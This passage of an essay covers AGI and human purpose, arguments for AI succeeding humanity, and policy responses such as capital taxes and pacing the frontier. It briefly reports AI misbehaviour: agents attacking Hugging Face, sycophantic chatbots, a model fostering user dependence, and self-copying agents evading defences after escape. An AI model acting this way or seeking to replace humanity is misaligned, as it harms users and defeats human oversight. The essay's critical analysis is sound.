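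A person can also be needed without being irreplaceable. If the bus driver had resigned, the company would have hired somebody else. Robert Dur and Max van Lent found in 2019 that only about 8% of some 100,000 workers in 47 countries thought their jobs were socially useless. Yet employers could have replaced nearly all of the 100,000. For most people, it seems to be enough that someone has to do the work and that they are the ones doing it. AGI would take that away, because the work would get done without anyone giving up their time.

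Parents are a harder case. A machine might one day feed and comfort a baby, but a father would still matter if his daughter wanted him in particular to read to her. But if the machine were much better at noticing when she was ill, he could not insist on keeping that job for the sake of his own sense of purpose, because she could be harmed. The runner, by contrast, harms nobody by refusing to take the bus. Surgeons and teachers are in the father's position, so some of the people whose work is most clearly useful would find it hardest to keep working for the sake of the work itself.

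### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought games could give people something to live for. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, want the ball in the hole but agree not to carry it there, because that rule makes golf possible. Suits imagined a world where machines grant every wish. He argued that people there would have nothing left to do but play games, and that this would be the ideal life.

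Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the blog of the legal scholar John Danaher, distinguishes games by design, such as golf, from games by default. Building a house becomes a game by default once a machine would build it on request, and so does looking for a scientific result that a machine already has. On this reading, people in Suits's world would still do many of the things they do now, and would do them for enjoyment.

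The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that nobody can say what people in that world would play. Suits excludes harm and wrongdoing, which Yorke thinks rules out boxing and Diplomacy, a board game in which players deceive one another. Suits also says the games must not be boring, and Yorke expects people with endless time to tire of games of chance and even chess.

Danaher has good answers to most of this. Perfect medicine could heal a boxer's injuries, and a bluff is hardly a lie when everyone has agreed to a game of bluffing. A game that eventually becomes dull can still be fun for years, and people can invent another. Human chess is also still popular, which suggests that a game stays interesting after machines master it.

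Yorke's deeper objection, which Danaher partly accepts, is that people who still get hungry and bored, and still want friends, have not escaped practical needs. Danaher adds that people easily turn wants into needs, so once machines supply food and shelter, they might pursue status with the same urgency. That would give them plenty of purpose, but not a very happy kind, because machines can't give everyone high status as they can give everyone food.

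Suits himself had doubts. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper foresees that some people will decide life is not worth living if it is only games, and will begin to tell themselves that houses built by hand are more valuable than houses built by machine. This suggests that at least some people want their efforts to make a difference outside the game, and no rule they invent for themselves can guarantee that.

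### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom supposes that people have built superintelligent AI safely, shared its benefits and reached what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains the book's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy.

Under shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, but people still have reasons to do things for themselves. A woman who wants to be fit must exercise, and she must learn Spanish to speak it with her grandmother. Under deep redundancy, tiny robots could condition her muscles as she slept, and AI could edit the language into her brain. She could still go running or study verbs, but she could get the same benefits without the effort.

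Bostrom considers shallow redundancy the easier problem. He proposes a leisure culture, which would teach people to live well through hobbies, art, sport, nature, conversation and spiritual life instead of employment. Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive. A leisure culture would mainly replace what Jahoda said a job provides, and it would let people choose whom they spent their days with.

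Bostrom responds to deep redundancy with what The Independent describes as "five rings of defence" against futility. These are pleasure, richer experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, artificial purpose and what he calls sociocultural entanglement. Cognitive enhancement might let people appreciate quantum physics or natural beauty in ways they can't now. Climbing Everest is an example of artificial purpose, since nobody has to do it.

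Sociocultural entanglement is the most promising of the five because it can make a person's effort necessary even when machines can do everything. If a man promises to knit his sister a scarf himself, a machine can't keep that promise for him, even if it can make a warmer scarf. The same can be true of caring for a loved one or honouring a dead parent's wishes, because who does it is part of the goal. But this works only while people want such things from one another. If his sister would be just as happy with the machine's scarf, he would be knitting only for fun.

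Whether such a life would be meaningful depends on what meaning requires. Hammerton explains that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. A medical researcher in deep utopia could love the idea of curing disease, but anyone she cured would have recovered without her. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good shouldn't be enough, and points out that his utopia would offer more chances to do so.

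His reply is more convincing for someone who wanted the sick to get well, since that has happened, than for someone who wanted to help them. The second person could be glad for the patients and still have lost something. Bostrom suggests that pleasure and beauty might make up for such losses, but Hammerton objects that he never says how to weigh them against meaning, so readers can't tell from the book whether the exchange is worth it.

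People in a still more advanced utopia could alter their own minds, and might remove the wish to be needed. In another review, *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bayesian Investor thinks Bostrom pays too little attention to Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, and suspects that Bostrom mistakes the values of Western academics for permanent human ones. This is a fair criticism, and someone who lived for millions of years might well outgrow the wish to be needed. But a monk who gives up striving after years of reflection has reasons for doing so, whereas a mother who took a drug to stop minding that her children never visited would feel better without having solved her problem.

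### Danaher's virtual utopia

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) expects automation to cause problems long before machines can do everything. He thinks work is bad for most people most of the time and welcomes its end, but he sees five threats from automation in the rest of life: machines could block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise attention, manipulate people and turn them into passive recipients of benefits.

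He considers two responses. People could become cyborgs to stay relevant in the real world, though he doubts this would be as practical or desirable as it sounds. Or they could turn to virtual worlds, where they would set their own goals and their efforts would count. He prefers the virtual option. He admits it looks like giving up, but argues that much of what people call reality is already virtual. Players weep over a league title, for example, even though it exists only because people agree on the rules for awarding it.

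Virtual worlds could plausibly restore achievement and activity, but they are a weak answer to the other threats on Danaher's list. Whoever ran such a world could see everything its inhabitants did, hold their attention and change the rules. People who had withdrawn into it would also struggle to notice how the machines outside were governing them. Danaher's utopia therefore needs trustworthy owners, or inhabitants who spend some of their time on politics.

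### What people say about AI and purpose

Surveys so far mostly ask people who still have work about tools they have chosen to use. In *Mind or Machine*, a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, 53% of active AI users said AI's role in their sense of purpose was mainly positive, 34% said it was mixed and 4% said it was mainly negative. People whom AI had pushed out of work they loved would be less likely to appear in such a sample. In Outward Intelligence's *Meaningful Purpose Study* of 1,260 people, 29% said AI tools did not help them at all to accomplish more in the activities that mattered most to them, and another 20% said the tools helped a little.

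Nearly half of the 1,000 American adults in a March survey doubted that a sense of purpose they had clarified with AI's help would still feel like their own, according to Verasight's *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI would feel* (2026). A person might reasonably accept a chatbot's help with a tax form and still want to work out alone what to live for.

When people imagine more capable AI, many still imagine working. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked voters what people should do for income and purpose if AI keeps taking over work, and nearly 1,000 answered in their own words. Many named care work or skilled trades, which assumes AI won't take over those jobs. Others questioned whether people should have to earn their income at all. Anthropic asked 80,508 people in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. About a third wanted more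 room for life, such as time or money, and about a quarter wanted to do better and more fulfilling work, according to IP Carrier's *Anthropic Survey Finds 81% of Respondents Think AI is Creating Value* (2026).

None of these questions isolates the loss that philosophers worry about. Even in its August 2025 survey about purpose, Gallup asked 4,475 American workers whether their work contributed to something important, helped others and gave them a sense of purpose each day. A worker could say yes to all three and still suspect that software could take over the job tomorrow. Researchers could ask people how useful their work feels, tell a randomly chosen half that an AI system can already do it equally well, and ask everyone again some weeks later.

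### Ashamed before machines

The Austrian philosopher Günther Anders thought people would suffer simply from comparing themselves with machines. In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), he described visiting an exhibition of machines with a friend, who fell silent and hid his hands behind his back, as if embarrassed by their clumsiness. Anders called this feeling Promethean shame, after the Titan who stole fire for humanity, and described it as "shame at not being a thing" (quoted in Fuchs, *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*).

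Anders explains that people can feel ashamed before things humans made because hardly anyone feels like their maker. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) quotes his remark that people encounter products as goods they can or can't afford, which remind them of what they lack rather than of what they can do. A few thousand engineers might take pride in a language model, but everyone else saw only a finished product that wrote better letters than they did.

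Fuchs notes that Anders deliberately exaggerated, and not everyone would react as his friend did. Few people feel ashamed that a crane is stronger than they are. The shame probably depends on whether the machine excels at something by which people judge themselves. Strength once mattered to far more people's self-respect than it does now, and those who care most about their intelligence may find AI hardest to bear. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* describes something similar in how people defer almost automatically to ChatGPT, or even to a spell checker.

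In 2025 Suqing Wu and colleagues reported four online studies that give this some support. Some of the 3,562 participants did a writing or planning task with a chatbot and then a different task alone. The chatbot improved their work on the first task, but during the second they felt less motivated and more bored than people who had worked alone throughout. They may have found their own efforts poor by comparison, as Anders would expect, or just resented returning to harder work. The studies covered only single sessions, and people might adjust to the change over time.

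The English translation of Anders's book has brought him new readers, and Against the Current (2026) reports that its publisher calls him "eerily predictive of current debates". He feared that ashamed people would eventually side with the machines and prefer what humans had made to humans themselves. A marathon runner has no such preference for buses, though they are faster than she is, because she doesn't measure herself against them. But people who judge their own worth by the machines' standards of speed and accuracy might find it hard to say why humans should remain.

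## Would it be bad if machines took humanity's place?

Some people now openly side with the machines, as Günther Anders feared. Successionists believe it would be acceptable or good for worthy AI successors to replace humanity. Most people would probably find that view repugnant, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with it, partly because the objection may depend on how humanity is replaced. A reason to condemn a massacre, for instance, may not apply if people freely decide to have no more children.

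### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the view its best-known image in his book *Mind Children* (1988) by presenting intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical essay, quotes his claim that human genes have "finally outsmarted themselves" by producing the machines that will take over. He thought people should welcome this, just as parents are glad when their children outlive them. But most families already have human children, and the machines would take those children's place.

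Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that succession to AI, or to people augmented by it, was inevitable. He argued that no organisation can impose a single plan on humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

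The last step in Sutton's argument is the weakest, because the most intelligent people seldom run countries. Sutton could answer that the gap between AI and people may be more like the gap between people and chimpanzees than the differences among people. Even if that is right, he would have shown only that succession will happen, not that it would be good.

Sutton accepts that being replaced by machines could go well or badly for humanity, but he encourages people to feel positive about it. He describes designed intelligence as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life, and says people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel replies that kinship is not much reason to welcome a successor, because the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand them the future. Sutton agrees that people should try to make the future good, and adds that any change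 should be voluntary.

Sutton has continued to make the case this year. In his 10 February talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But when an investor asked him in Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* whether humans would become irrelevant if his new company succeeded, he answered, "I don't think that's true at all." He expects the world to become more interesting for them. The two positions are compatible only if people can lose control of the future and still matter in it.

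Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, asks more of a successor. In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he introduces a podcast series about the kinds of intelligence that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "worthy successor". People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He thinks people should consider letting AI carry the flame if it could take it further and experience forms of bliss and value that they can't imagine.

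A researcher from a large AI company told Vox's reporter that he didn't mind if humans died out, because AI has learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on. This is a much worse argument than Faggella's, because a library also preserves human writing, and few people would be content to leave only a library behind.

### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit thinks successionism spreads because it relieves discomfort. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he points out that most people who build AI know the argument that much more capable minds might not stay under human control, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Many feel sad about becoming obsolete, but grew up believing that technology makes life better. He argues that successionism resolves these conflicts by making the builders heroes on the right side of history. It also draws on ideas that people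 already respect, such as the struggle against racism.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor offers a social explanation in *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026). She argues that people have lost faith in one another because they are lonelier, more tired and less certain about the future. She thinks some then mistake this loss of faith, a symptom of a troubled society, for a more enlightened way of thinking.

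Several readers of Kulveit's essay objected. One, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, said that it was bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Another cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that worrying about AI appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have a secret, important insight. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the spread of AI pessimism. He still thinks successionism needs a special explanation, because almost no philosophers endorse it and those who examine it find obvious mistakes.

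The critics are right that none of this refutes successionism, since a belief can be true even if people hold it because it comforts them. But if Kulveit is correct, the view's popularity among AI researchers is poor evidence for it, because they have the most to gain from believing it. The argument for successionism has to be judged on its premises, which one philosopher has set out with unusual care.

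### The argument for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should eventually bring about its own extinction. His reasoning has four steps.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble human ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, but without human vices, illness and ageing.
2. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who comes to exist.
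3. The land, energy and effort that support human lives could support artificial beings with much better lives.
4. Once that is possible, humanity should therefore make way for them.

The moral argument depends mostly on the second step. Suppose a country burns all its coal for a small gain and leaves its descendants a ruined climate. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so in 200 years the country's people are different from those who would otherwise have been born. They can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. Most people still think the policy is wrong, which suggests that the quality of future lives matters whoever lives them.

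Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this must also accept that there is a reason to choose better lives over merely decent ones. Choosing the worse of two futures is the same act whether we call it harming the future or failing to help it. He adds that nearly every large policy will do some harm in the far future, so if only harms counted, nearly all of them would be forbidden.

One reply to the argument for replacing people with happier machines is that we have reason to make existing beings happy, but no reason to create new happy ones. If so, machines that are never built lose nothing, and any harm to living people counts against replacing them. But this view has trouble explaining why it was wrong to burn coal if the people who suffer from it would otherwise never have been born. A more modest reply is that people owe their successors good lives but not the best possible ones, just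 as parents don't wrong their daughter by going to the cinema instead of paying for an extra violin lesson each week.

Shiller answers three other objections. Some philosophers think that struggle and imperfection make life valuable, but he replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections improve their lives. Another objection is that people could perfect themselves rather than be replaced. He expects that to be harder than designing new beings from scratch, and human bodies would still need farmland. The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He thinks artificial beings could add more, and that small communities of humans could remain.

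Shiller takes the argument further than most successionists do. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that people should also replace all other animal life, because wild animals suffer so much. He acknowledges that readers may see the paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

### Would the successors feel anything?

If artificial beings had no experiences, their lives would contain no happiness, however cheerfully they behaved. Faggella's torch would have gone out.

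Shiller mostly assumes that artificial consciousness is possible, but he sketches an argument for it. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, engineers could combine them into a creature that behaves like a person because similar processes go on inside it. People already infer that other animals have experiences for this kind of reason.

The inference from behaviour is much weaker for today's chatbots. A dog doesn't learn to yelp from descriptions of pain, whereas a language model has learned from millions of descriptions of feelings and could produce convincing ones whether or not it felt anything. Researchers would have to compare what happens inside the two kinds of mind, and they don't agree on which similarities matter. Shiller concedes that doubting whether people could ever know is "a very reasonable stance", but warns that this doubt leaves the moral question open, since better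 science might remove it.

If one simply multiplies value by probability, uncertainty about whether artificial beings would feel anything doesn't always favour caution. Suppose the same resources could produce three times as much well-being in artificial lives as in human ones, but there is only a 30% chance that the artificial beings would feel anything. Replacement then has 0.9 times the expected value of keeping people, which makes it slightly worse. If artificial lives could produce a thousand times as much well-being, replacement would have the higher expected value even if that chance were just over one in a thousand.

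Few people would accept extinction on those odds. One good reason besides fear is that humanity can study the question and decide later, but it can't undo its extinction. Kulveit argues more generally that because people don't fully understand consciousness or meaning, they might destroy something valuable before learning to recognise it.

### Can better lives make up for the ones they replace?

The argument from value fails as a defence of killing, unless people matter only for the well-being they contain. Nobody thinks a murderer makes up for his crime by fathering a child who is happier than his victim. The victim had plans, friends and a claim to go on living, and the child's happiness does nothing for her.

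It is less clear whether humanity as a whole can be lost in the same way when nobody dies early. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with slightly better ones. On this view, a museum has reason not to burn a good painting to make room for a better one, and human languages, friendships and family lines deserve some protection because they already exist. The argument has limits. It would also have favored keeping horse-drawn transport in cities, and Cohen didn't claim that keeping things always outweighs improving them.

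In the Vox article, Sigal Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to the claim that the universe itself would prefer AI. But conscious artificial beings would be valuable to themselves too, so her point doesn't show that their happiness has no value.

Replacement might also harm the last human generations more than Shiller allows. Much of what people do, from planting oaks to studying cancer, makes more sense if somebody will be there afterwards. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that human-like machines could help by continuing a shared way of life after people die. That might satisfy someone who wanted her songs sung in 200 years, but not someone who wanted great-grandchildren. Danaher's argument also gives people a reason to create such machines alongside their own children, which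 doesn't require humanity to end.

### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a takeover by digital minds. The word implies that favouring humans is like racism. Shiller likewise compares attachment to one's species with bias towards one's own race or sex, and asks readers to set that attachment aside.

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison with racism in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which to measure how much human beings matter. He also observed that racists, when pressed, usually make false claims that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous, whereas "She's a human being" works as a reason without any such claim. Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who proposed to run the Earth better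 than people do. He thought the remaining question for anyone tempted to help them would be "Which side are you on?"

That question has an ugly history, because people have also asked it in defence of nations and races. Williams was also thinking mainly of animals, which can't ask for a justification of how people treat them. An AI system could ask for one, and if it were conscious, "because we are human" would be a weak answer to a complaint about cruelty.

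Partiality is easier to defend when it has limits. A mother may feed her own son before a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's food to do it. By the same standard, people may keep their place in the world and leave it to their children, but they may not torture a conscious machine. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton thinks treating powerful AI as a slave would be unethical. He could be right about that and still be wrong that people should make way for AI, because people can refuse to enslave AI without giving up their place to it.

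### Who could choose this for everyone?

Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only through force or trickery. He also argues that people alive today have no right to end humanity on behalf of everyone who might come later. Successionists could reply that keeping humans in charge is also a choice made for later generations. But those generations could reverse that choice, while extinction would leave no humans to reverse it.

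Shiller rules out force and suicide. He would not stop anyone from having children, and he imagines each generation being much smaller than the last, with artificial companions for the final few. If every couple had one child, a population of 8 billion would take 23 generations, or about 575 years, to fall below 1,000, so people would have time to change their minds.

But Shiller's proposal would probably not lead to extinction if it stayed voluntary. Suppose 99% of people chose to have no children, while the other 1% had three per couple and taught their descendants to do the same. The human population would fall to 80 million, then grow by half each generation and return to 8 billion in about 300 years. To prevent this, somebody would have to pressure the families who refused, or give the land and energy they needed to machines.

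### Would the likely successors be worthy ones?

Successionists usually defend an ideal successor, but companies may build something different. Kulveit accuses them of arguing that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treating this as support for whatever form is likely. He can imagine a much wiser humanity choosing a handover after long thought, but he considers that very different from a handover produced by competition.

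He also warns against mistaking an AI's persuasiveness for moral wisdom. Some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o grew emotionally dependent on the characters it played, gave them resources and campaigned for AI rights, yet hardly anyone would want that model to control the future. A more capable system might convince far more people that it was worthy, so its popularity would be poor evidence that it deserved to succeed humanity.

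Shiller's assumption that designers could easily leave out human vices also looks weaker than it did in 2017. Developers train today's models on human writing and reward them for results, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. This gives successionists who take worthiness seriously a strong reason to oppose handing power to anything like current systems, though it doesn't show that a worthy successor is impossible.

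### Four kinds of replacement

Machines could take humanity's place in at least four ways, and an argument that is decisive against one can be almost irrelevant to another.

| Form | Would living people be killed? | Could people consent? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent replacement | Yes | No | It kills people who want to live |
| Voluntary decline in births | No | Only if nearly every family agreed | It is irreversible once complete, and the successors might feel nothing |
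| Gradual transformation | Not necessarily | One person at a time, but perhaps under pressure | What people value could disappear without anyone choosing to give it up |
| Coexistence as a minority | No | Yes, if they could still refuse | People might depend on the majority's goodwill |

Violently replacing humanity would be wrong even if the machines that took its place were conscious, happy and wise. People need not favor humans over machines to condemn it.

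If machines took humanity's place because people chose to have fewer children, nobody would be killed. Whether the change was bad would then depend much more on whether the machines would have experiences and whether people may favour their own kind. A couple who preferred to raise an artificial child would wrong nobody, but the choice belongs to them, and a government that decided all couples should do so would be taking it away.

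Gradual transformation makes partiality harder to apply, because there may be no generation at which humans' descendants stop being human. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo wrote this year of "the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Vox objects that humanity has never been fixed, since even farming changed the shape of human jaws. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to keep the species exactly as it is, but it doesn't show that every change is welcome. A biologist at Faggella's symposium expected only a select group to make it through a merger with AI. For everyone else, that merger could amount to replacement.

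Coexistence is the hardest of the four to condemn. The Trajectory's *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life* (2025) reports that Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, imagines AGI as a new kind of cell joining the tissue of intelligent life. Cells in a tissue work together, so in this picture people could live alongside AGI.

Letting people keep a small share of resources would also give successionists nearly everything they want. Suppose artificial beings got ten times as much well-being as people from the same resources. With all 100 units of resources, they would produce 1,000 units of well-being. If people kept one unit of resources, the total would be 991. Ending humanity would therefore add less than 1%, and if the artificial beings turned out to feel nothing, it would leave no well-being at all. Even a little weight on partiality, consent or caution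 is enough to favour letting people stay.

This calculation shows why a majority of happy machines would have little reason to want people gone, but it doesn't give people any power to insist on their share. Mountain gorillas are in much the same position. Their numbers have grown since the 1980s, to about a thousand, because people decided to protect them, and people also decide how much forest they get.

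## What could keep people provided for and in control?

Unlike mountain gorillas, which can't buy their forest or vote on who manages it, people can still own property and vote. This gives them a chance to secure their position before machines can do all their work. But a remedy for one loss may do nothing for another. A monthly cheque can replace a wage, for example, but it doesn't give the recipient a say over who runs the country.

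### Replacing wages

People could live without wages if they received enough of the income from capital. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them, close to the long-run American share that Kulveit and colleagues cite. The remaining 40 units go to capital, which is too little to replace all wages. If the labour share fell to 10% and output stayed the same, capital income would be 90 units, and two-thirds of it would replace the original 60.

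| Output | Labour share | Wages | Capital income | Extra needed to bring workers back to 60 | Share of capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 | 50 | 56% |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 | 40 | 22% |
| 300 | 10% | 30 | 270 | 30 | 11% |

Growth makes it much easier to keep workers as well off as they are today, but not to keep their share of the economy at 60%, which would take 56% of capital income however large output became. Some capital income must also pay for replacing worn-out machines. If a third of it did, the 56% in the first row would rise to 83% of what was left.

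The simplest way to deliver the money is to pay everyone the same amount in cash. In OpenResearch's trial, people who received $1,000 a month worked only slightly less, which suggests that a modest payment wouldn't lead many to give up their jobs. But the money came from outside donors, so the trial can't show how a government would pay for such a scheme.

### What to tax

Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so if machines replace workers, they could lose that revenue just as more people need help. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, suggest replacing it in two stages. As long as people do most of the consuming, governments should mainly tax consumption. An owner who lives on dividends pays the tax when she spends them, and if the rate never changes, she gains nothing by spending earlier or later. Because a tax on machines would discourage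 firms from building them, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing the AI services that consumers buy and leaving most taxes on computing hardware and robots for later.

Consumption taxes would raise too little if AI systems came to control resources and used them for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a growing stock. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI-controlled capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%. Suppose AI systems turn 100 units of capital into 120 each year. A tax that took all the growth would raise 20 units every year. A 4% tax would raise only 4.8 units in the first year, but the stock would keep growing, and from the twelfth year the tax would raise more than 20 units a year. If people cared more about a steady income, the best rate in this example would be about 11%.

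The model assumes AI systems would pay the tax. Brookings, which published the paper, discloses that Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

Consumption taxes could also fund an income for everyone and still leave a few people owning nearly everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel therefore propose a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital. They argue that once machines can replace workers, adding more machines will no longer raise wages, so the people who start rich and save the most will own a growing share of the wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022.

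Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily. People seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, so taxing inheritances would discourage saving less. Taxing land and other natural resources would discourage it even less, but they provide only about 5% of income, far too little to replace most wages.

The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a capital tax would hurt the workers it was meant to help. He says savers won't invest unless they earn a certain return after tax. If they want 4% and the tax takes half the return, investments have to earn 8%. They skip investments that would earn 5% or 6%, so workers have fewer machines and their wages fall. The fast-multiplying, easily moved robots that Trammell and Patel expect would make the problem worse. A worldwide tax would stop owners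 from moving capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

This objection is strong while most people live on wages, but it weakens as the labour share falls. If a capital tax lowered wages by a tenth, workers would lose 6 units when wages made up 60 of every 100 units of income, but only 1 when wages made up 10. In the second case, a 20% tax on capital income could raise up to 18 units for them, minus any loss from reduced investment. Albrecht also doubts that the labour share will approach zero, because AI hardware goes out of date so fast that investors may stop adding to it. Governments should probably rely on consumption taxes first and tax capital more heavily only if wages become a small part of income.

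### Owning the machines

Governments could also give people a stake in AI companies before those companies earn most of the world's income. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public investment funds, "windfall clauses" (in which companies promise to share exceptional profits), and Universal Basic Capital (which would give everyone shares). These would pay little if AI fell short of expectations and much more if it transformed the economy, so nobody would have to predict which would happen.

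Norway's oil fund shows how large a public fund would need to be to provide for people. It holds over $300,000 per inhabitant, but withdrawing 3% a year would pay each person only about $9,000. A fund invested in AI might earn far higher returns, but if a government waited for proof of those returns, it would have to pay much more for its shares.

Windfall clauses cost governments nothing, but companies can later drop them. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, leaving the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company's shares.

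Individual shares would be harder to take back, but poor people might have to sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's most valuable industry. A government could forbid people to sell their shares, or, as Trammell and Patel suggest, limit how fast people with little wealth can spend it.

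### Keeping a say

Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring how much influence people are losing. Economists could estimate AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They could also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Political scientists could track how hard new laws are for people to understand. A law may be complicated just because its subject is, so no single measure would prove much. But if several measures kept rising together, voters would have a warning while they could still respond.

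Governments could also restrict what AI systems may own or decide. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Each limit reduces the value AI can produce, so companies have a reason to evade it, and countries that reject the limits may grow faster than those that adopt them.

The law could reserve certain roles for people. European data protection law has done a little of this since 2018 by giving people a right, with exceptions, to refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. But human involvement can become a formality. An official who approves 300 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each. People who do overrule an AI can also make its results worse, as happened in the experiment with fake hotel reviews.

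Reserving a role for humans makes more sense when it matters who decides than when people only want the right answer. A patient wants an accurate diagnosis, but a defendant may reasonably want other citizens to judge her. The case for reserving roles is strongest for soldiers and police officers, because they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Reserving these roles could also do the most harm, since a country with a slower army might lose a war.

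Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would represent individual citizens. If a ministry published a 2,000-page proposal, a tenant's delegate could read it overnight, find the clause that affected her rent and file an objection. Today only people who can afford lobbyists get that kind of help.

The evidence on whether AI delegates would work is mixed. AI can already out-argue expert debaters, but chatbots tend to endorse their users' suspicions, and a good representative sometimes has to tell clients they are wrong. If ten million delegates ran on one company's model, that company could influence the opinions of ten million people. Governments could reduce this danger by imposing a duty of loyalty like a lawyer's and guaranteeing people the right to switch delegates. But even a loyal delegate can achieve little if government ministries are free to ignore it.

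### Limits on copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warned about evolvable AI, want people to keep control of how AI systems reproduce. Rules could target any of the three conditions for natural selection. For example, a regulator could require a person to authorise each new copy, or forbid agents from passing on instructions they had rewritten.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents, which could succeed without catching every copy. An escaped population shrinks if each agent leaves, on average, fewer than one surviving copy. If each agent tries to make five copies, defenders must block more than 80% of the attempts. But selection would favor agents that evade the defenses. A variant that got half its copies through would leave an average of 2.5 and soon become common.

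Cloud companies could do much of the enforcement of a ban on self-copying AI by checking who rents their computers and shutting down unauthorised agents. Open-weight models are harder to control because people can run them on their own machines. The ban also wouldn't affect AI that people choose to copy, including systems that put other people out of work.

### Slowing down

Most of these measures would take years to design and pass, and AI may change faster than that. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It seeks the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, and argues that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

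In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI progress has to slow enough for safety work to keep up. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

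- Companies would assess risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally, as well as before they released it.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test and audit models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access close to that of employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
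- Regulators could block models that fell short of safety standards matched to their abilities.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast AI did the research, so the limit would matter most when AI was improving fastest. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 a year. The wait would apply only after a large gain in ability, so companies might evade it by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

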